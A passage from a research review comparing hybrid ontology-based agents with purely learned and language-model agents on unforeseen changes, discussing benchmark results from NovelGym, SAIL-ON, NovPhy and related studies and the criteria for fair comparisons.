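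Written rules make part of this knowledge visible. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test short sequences of actions and record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. A person can read and correct these files, but the knowledge that led the model to propose the rules remains hidden in its weights.

Running costs are a further obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Even at one cent per decision, controlling a junction that needs a decision every five seconds would cost $173 a day. A small trained policy or a rule program costs almost nothing to run. A controller could save money by calling the model only in unfamiliar situations, or by using it to draft rules in advance.

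These costs are falling quickly. Frieder compressed an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, within a nine-hour limit. Purely symbolic programs are far cheaper but so far much less capable. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program without neural networks that costs about $0.000035 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. It solved 13% of the public test puzzles. According to Faisal, the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91% on the private test puzzles.

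### Sutton's argument and the scarcity of rare events

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but loses in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook systems that relied on expert knowledge. Sutton explained that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can exploit it keep improving. Built-in knowledge does not grow in the same way, and it can make a system too complicated to scale up. If he is right, engineers would do better to work on general methods of search and learning than on ontologies.

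The history of the ARC benchmarks largely fits this pattern. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. This approach dominated for three years. In 2024, neural networks that kept training on each new puzzle reached 53.5%. GPT-6 Astra had no written rules for the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude the opposite from their Atari tests. They argue that more computation, larger networks and longer training do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended task, and they recommend building in human assumptions, such as that the world consists of objects. Their results show that training on 200 million frames of one game does not make up for a lack of variety. But their agents had neither varied training nor pretrained knowledge, so the tests do not show how far general methods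 can go with both.

A more serious objection is that a general method still needs data, and rare events are where data are scarcest. If an event occurs on average with probability $p$ per hour, the chance that $N$ hours of training do not contain it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event at junctions, each occurring on average once in a million hours. A million hours of recordings, about a year's worth from 114 junctions, would miss about 370 of them. Ten million hours would probably include them all, but would still miss about 37% of the kinds that are ten times rarer. A single recorded case may also not be enough to learn from. An engineer, however, can write a rule for a very rare event as easily as for a common one.

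Simulation can make a rare event common in training, but only if someone has thought of it. Pretrained models are a better solution because they learn from other people's experience. For example, they can learn about ambulances from text, even though ambulances may be rare at a particular junction. Data remain scarce only for events that hardly anyone has written about or that depend on local facts. A model won't know that the city's new ambulances are too tall for a certain bridge unless someone supplies that fact, either as a triple in a knowledge base or as a sentence in the model's instructions.

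ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can sometimes manage without earlier data by experimenting. The remaining hard cases are events that are rare everywhere, happen only once and allow no safe experiment. If nobody has written a rule for such an event, a language model can still reason from similar cases, which an ontology can hardly do without a matching concept.

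## Direct comparisons of hybrid and purely learned agents

Text or varied training can teach a purely learned agent much of what an engineer would write in an ontology. To test whether the ontology still adds anything, experimenters have to compare agents that differ only in whether they have it. Most published comparisons fall short, usually because the baseline had less information or because the designers of the hybrid agent also chose the unforeseen events.

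### What a fair test requires

The baseline needs the same knowledge as the hybrid agent, in a form it can use. Otherwise, the test may show only that more information helps. At the junction, an engineer could give the baseline an input that marks emergency vehicles, a reward that weights an ambulance's waiting time more heavily, or a pretrained vision network that recognises ambulances. A language model could read the traffic rules as text. If the hybrid agent still does better, its explicit classes and rules are probably the reason.

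The agents also need comparable preparation. Experimenters can easily match training steps and tuning effort. Expert labour is harder to match, because nobody knows how many training steps a day of ontology writing is worth. One solution is to give the baseline's engineers as many hours to design its inputs and rewards as the experts spent writing the ontology.

Someone other than the ontology's author should choose the unforeseen events. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, point out that designers have often evaluated their own agents, so the events were not truly unanticipated. This can distort the results. Goel and colleagues' agent, which acts in a Minecraft-like environment, has a detector for anything new in camera images. They set its threshold so that 95% of its alarms were correct on changes the developers knew about. When an outside team supplied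 the changes, only 85% of the alarms were correct, although the detector caught more of the changed episodes (85% instead of 67%).

The number of runs has to suit the variation between them. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In RAPid-Learn's test with the new rubber tree, guided exploration saved nearly 9,000 steps, but the standard deviation was over 20,000. Confirming a saving of that size would take about 80 runs of each version. With only three runs, as in WorldCloner's tests, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than twice the standard deviation.

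If the ontology causes the gain, removing only the ontology should remove the gain. In EXPLORER's hard games, more than half of the gain remained without WordNet. A stricter control keeps the whole program but scrambles the ontology, for example by assigning each object to a random class. If the agent does just as well, the gain comes from something else, such as a larger network. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng and Balloch, 2021) compares an agent that stores a game's rules as a knowledge graph with two other useful controls: a plain reinforcement learner, which has no graph, and a strong fixed strategy, which cannot adapt.

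### NovelGym's crafting task

In NovelGym's main test, the agent again has to make a pogo stick, this time in 13 steps. It mines platinum and diamond, makes a plank and a stick, taps a tree for rubber, trades platinum for titanium and assembles everything at a crafting table. Goel and colleagues implemented 12 changes to this world and tested five. Depending on the change, trees break only with an axe, the trader deals only with an agent standing one cell away, a fence surrounds every tree, the crafting table is on fire, or a chest contains all the ingredients.

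The two hybrid agents used RAPid-Learn's method, with PPO as the learner. The two purely learned agents learned the whole task with PPO and continued training after the change. One agent of each type also had a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly. All four had the same kind of sensor, which gives the distance to each type of object in eight directions, and all succeeded every time before the change. The table shows how many steps each agent took to adapt, averaged over ten runs.

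| Change | Hybrid | Hybrid, curiosity | Learned | Learned, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 68,160 | 71,040 | 114,240 | 169,440 |
| Trader | 96,480 | 102,720 | 350,880 | 227,040 |
| Fence | 66,400 | 69,120 | 701,760 | 854,400 |
| Fire | 252,000 | 263,520 | 127,200 | 372,960 |
| Chest | No reaction | No reaction | 24,000 (fixed) | 24,000 (fixed) |

The better hybrid agent adapted faster than the better purely learned agent by a factor of 1.7 with the axe, 2.4 with the trader and more than ten with the fence. With the fire, the plain learned agent needed half as many steps as the better hybrid. The paper states that the hybrids adapted faster to every change, but its figures contradict this. All four differences are large compared with the variation between runs.

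Goel and colleagues do not explain the result for the fire. One possibility is that the missing step is unusually long, since the agent has to find a bucket of water, bring it to the table and use it there. The hybrid agent learns this with a new network, whereas the learned agent starts from one already trained for four million steps in this world.

An agent counts as adapted only after succeeding in at least 90% of attempts over five periods of 4,800 steps, so every time in the first four rows includes at least 24,000 steps spent confirming that the agent had adapted. Subtracting those steps would raise the hybrid's advantage with the axe from a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

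The next table compares the versions without the curiosity bonus on three other measures, with the hybrid agent's result first in each cell.

| Change | Success before adapting | Success after adapting | Extra steps per attempt after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 31% / 0% | 100% / 97% | 117 / 63 |
| Trader | 50% / 6% | 96% / 96% | 123 / 89 |
| Fence | 59% / 0% | 95% / 92% | 169 / 91 |
| Fire | 0% / 0% | 95% / 96% | 143 / 103 |

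Success before adapting is the closest measure of generalisation, and the hybrid agent did much better on it in three of the four cases. Part of this advantage may be luck that only a hybrid agent can use. If its untrained learner happens to break a fence while trying random actions, its planner can finish the task.

After adapting, however, the hybrid agent was always slower at the task. The published formula for this measure has the opposite sign, but the paper treats lower values as better, so the values must count extra steps. The learned agent might therefore suit a factory that changes once a year, since it recovers slowly but then spends less time on each order.

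The hybrid agents never reacted to the chest, because no action failed. The learned agents made some use of it but saved only about three steps. In principle, an agent could go to the chest, empty it, walk to the table and build the pogo stick in about four steps instead of 13.

The learned agents received some of the planner's knowledge in their original training, when they earned rewards for intermediate goals from its plan, such as breaking the platinum and crafting the stick. After the change, they earned a reward only for the finished pogo stick. The hybrid agents still had the planner for the remaining steps, and they lost points whenever they reached a state from which it could find no plan. The comparison would have been fairer if the learned agents had kept their intermediate rewards. The results also include no agent that only plans, and the group that developed RAPid-Learn chose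 which changes to test.

### Hidden changes in SAIL-ON

For SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023, DARPA selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups, according to Holder and colleagues. The agents played Angry Birds, Monopoly, a Minecraft-like game and the first-person shooter ViZDoom, balanced a pole on a cart, or recognised images and activities. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a military one.

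In each trial, the agent begins with normal tasks. At a point unknown to it, the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end of the trial. A baseline agent with no special means of handling novelty faces the same tasks. The evaluators then compute two main scores, where $P_\alpha$ is the performance of the agent under test and $P_\beta$ that of the baseline:

$$\mathrm{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad \mathrm{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

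Suppose a change cuts the baseline's success rate from 80% to 30%, while the tested agent succeeds 60% of the time. The agent's novelty reaction performance (NRP) is then 0.75 and its performance task improvement (PTI) is 0.67. PTI is misleading by itself because an agent that succeeds 2% of the time also scores 0.67 if the baseline succeeds 1% of the time.

The Monopoly evaluators kept secret the program that generated changes to the game. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a library of 45 to 50 changes to classes, attributes and representations. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives an independent evaluator's results for a planning-based agent. Each trial was 100 games against three standard opponents. The table compares this agent with the best competing team's agent.

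| Change | Changes detected, planning agent | Games won, planning agent | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
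| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The planning agent won more games than the best competitor in eight of the nine changed settings. Much of this lead did not come from adaptation, because the agent was already ahead by 13 percentage points in the normal game. It lost its lead only with hard changes to classes, which an agent's existing concepts are least likely to cover. The teams' agents also differed in many ways besides whether they planned or learned, so the table cannot show which approach is better.

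The labels "easy" and "hard", which SAIL-ON's teams added to the novelty hierarchy (*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, 2023), did not predict the results well. The planning agent won more games with hard changes to representations than with easy ones. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a change's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on the agent.

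In the Minecraft-like game, an outside team tested the hybrid agent of Goel and colleagues in 864 tournaments of 50 episodes each. The control was a simple planner that could not handle novelty. The version of the agent without the learner achieved an NRP of 74%, meaning its average score after a change was 74% of the control's score before the change. This average includes changes the developers already knew about. The score also subtracts points for every action, so exploring lowers a learner's score even if it eventually succeeds.

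Detecting a change and coping with it were largely separate. The version without the learner detected 61% of changes in what other characters do and reached its goal in 94% of those episodes. When relations between things changed, it detected 96% of the changes but reached its goal only 48% of the time. Holder and colleagues report the same pattern across the programme. Some agents coped well because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed.

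They also found that characterising a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it. This is a reason for caution about ontologies, since classifying unfamiliar things is one of their main claimed benefits. But the agents had to describe changes using the programme's own hierarchy, and categories such as "event" and "interaction" give an agent very little guidance on what to do. Learning that a vehicle is an ambulance is far more useful if a rule for ambulances already exists.

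The programme also produced a more direct comparison between a symbolic agent and a deep learner. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, which plans with an explicit model of its environment and repairs the model when events diverge from its predictions. In an early test on the cart and pole, HYDRA returned to its best performance within 20 episodes of a change, much faster than a DQN. However, unlike the DQN, HYDRA started with a written model of the system.

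Holder and colleagues consider hybrid agents promising but say that more work is needed to identify the best designs. They do not rank symbolic, learned and hybrid agents, and they leave a complete review of the results to others. The group includes a member of DARPA and a member of one of the agent teams, so they are not outside observers. Hidden changes are essential for a fair test, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the programme's secrecy makes it difficult for reviewers to verify the results.

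### Hand-coded and learned agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy*, a benchmark from one of the evaluation teams, used SAIL-ON's trial format to compare learning agents with agents that follow hand-coded physical rules. It applied eight changes to five kinds of task, such as rolling a ball into a target, and ran 40 trials of each combination. The table gives the share of tasks passed among the last 20 of each trial's 40 changed tasks, when an agent had had time to adapt. One version of the DQN stopped learning before the change, another continued its usual training, and a third used NAPPING, an add-on for adapting to novelty. The last column gives the better result of two hand-coded agents from an Angry Birds competition.

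| Change | People | DQN, fixed | DQN, still training | DQN with NAPPING | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects have a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% | 40% |
| A fan blows sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% | 5% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% | 8% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 30% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
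| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% | 9% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 13% |

The DQN with NAPPING did much better than the hand-coded agents on most changes. But unlike them, it had trained on the normal version of every task and received a warning from the experimenters when the change began. The fixed DQN, the only one of the three that tests pure generalisation, handled a new colour reasonably well but almost every other change badly.

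The adaptive agents failed with the moved slingshot and inverted gravity because they relied on a supplied program that calculates a bird's trajectory under normal conditions. They could learn to choose different targets but could not correct the program, so their learning did not help. With inverted gravity, even an agent that shot at random did slightly better than the adaptive agents, at 3%. Built-in knowledge can therefore limit a learning agent when that knowledge no longer matches the world.

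People adapted best overall, and they adapted faster than the agents. The 47 participants had only four changed tasks per trial, and their scores in the table come from the last two.

### Language models and disclosed changes

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on the same problem. They gave seven models computer tasks in which a program had secretly broken an assumption behind a successful solution, for example by making a folder read-only. The program kept a change only if the old solution failed and another still worked. Average success fell by 31, 26 and 16 percentage points on three sets of tasks. The models often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Training on changed environments improved performance on changed tasks outside the training set.

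Singh and colleagues did not test a symbolic agent, and the models they tested are weaker than the best current ones, but one of their controls would be useful in tests of ontologies. They repeated the tasks with a sentence added to the instructions telling the models what had changed, but not what to do about it, and the models recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. An experimenter could likewise give a language model the contents of an ontology as text. If the model then did as well as the hybrid agent, the benefit would come from the knowledge rather than from the formal notation or the reasoner.

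### The main experiments side by side

The table covers the same questions for the main experiments from earlier sections and for NovelGym. "Neither" means that an experiment measured performance in conditions also present during training.

| Experiment | Unforeseen event | What the baseline knew | Who chose the event | What it measured | Outcome for the hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory sensors, Ghanadbashi and colleagues | Corrupted readings | The same readings, without correction rules | Designers of the hybrid agent | Neither | 8% to 24% higher utilisation |
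| Heating, Ghanadbashi | Corrupted temperatures | The same readings, without repair | Designer | Generalisation, then brief adaptation | Without extra training, 6% less time outside the range with PPO and 5% more with DDPG |
| Traffic grid, Ghanadbashi | Special vehicles | No instruction to favour them | Designer | Neither | 6% to 98% less waiting for these vehicles |
| Class abstraction, Höpner and colleagues | New objects of known classes | The same word vectors, without classes | Experimenters, but not WordNet's authors | Generalisation | 0.94 of the points against 0.85 |
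| EXPLORER, Basu and colleagues | New objects of known classes | The text of the game | Experimenters, but not WordNet's authors | Generalisation | 0.83 against 0.30 on hard games, 0.64 against 0.73 on medium ones |
| SR-DQN, Veronese and colleagues | Larger tasks | No rules, or rewards for parts of the task | Designers | Neither (sample efficiency) | Higher return on most tasks |
| RDQ, Nikonova and colleagues | Moved dangers, new speeds and levels | No rules, and in one game no list of objects | Designers | Both | Smaller losses in two games, faster learning in the third |
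| RAPid-Learn, Goel and colleagues | Changed recipes and obstacles | Rewards for intermediate products | Designers | Adaptation | About 40 times faster where both adapted |
| NovelGym, Goel and colleagues | Changed rules, obstacles and a shortcut | Rewards from the plan, but only before the change | Designers | Mainly adaptation | Faster with three changes, slower with one, no reaction to one |
| WorldCloner, Balloch and colleagues | A different key, changed lava | No written rules, though one baseline learned a world model | Designers | Adaptation | About half of PPO's steps, but slower than DreamerV2 with the new key |
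| Minecraft-like game, Goel and colleagues | 288 changes of many kinds | No purely learned baseline | Outside team, with 72 changes hidden | Mainly adaptation | 64.4% success without the learner, 66.6% with it |

The largest gains come from the traffic grid and RAPid-Learn, the experiments whose baselines were least evenly matched with the hybrid agents. These gains are real and could be useful in practice, but a simpler way of supplying the same knowledge might have produced many of them.

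Class abstraction comes closest to meeting the criteria. WordNet was not built for the game, the baseline had the same word vectors, and the agents had no further training with the new objects. Giving an agent the same hierarchy encoded as vectors did not help, so the information alone cannot explain the gain. However, a new object of a known class is among the mildest kinds of unforeseen event.

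The only experiment in the table with hidden events has no purely learned baseline, and its controlled comparison tests the value of adding a learner rather than an ontology. To test the ontology's value, an experimenter could freeze its contents, let an outside team choose the events, and compare the hybrid agent's first response with that of the same agent using a scrambled ontology. A language model that reads the original ontology as text would be a good third agent to compare.
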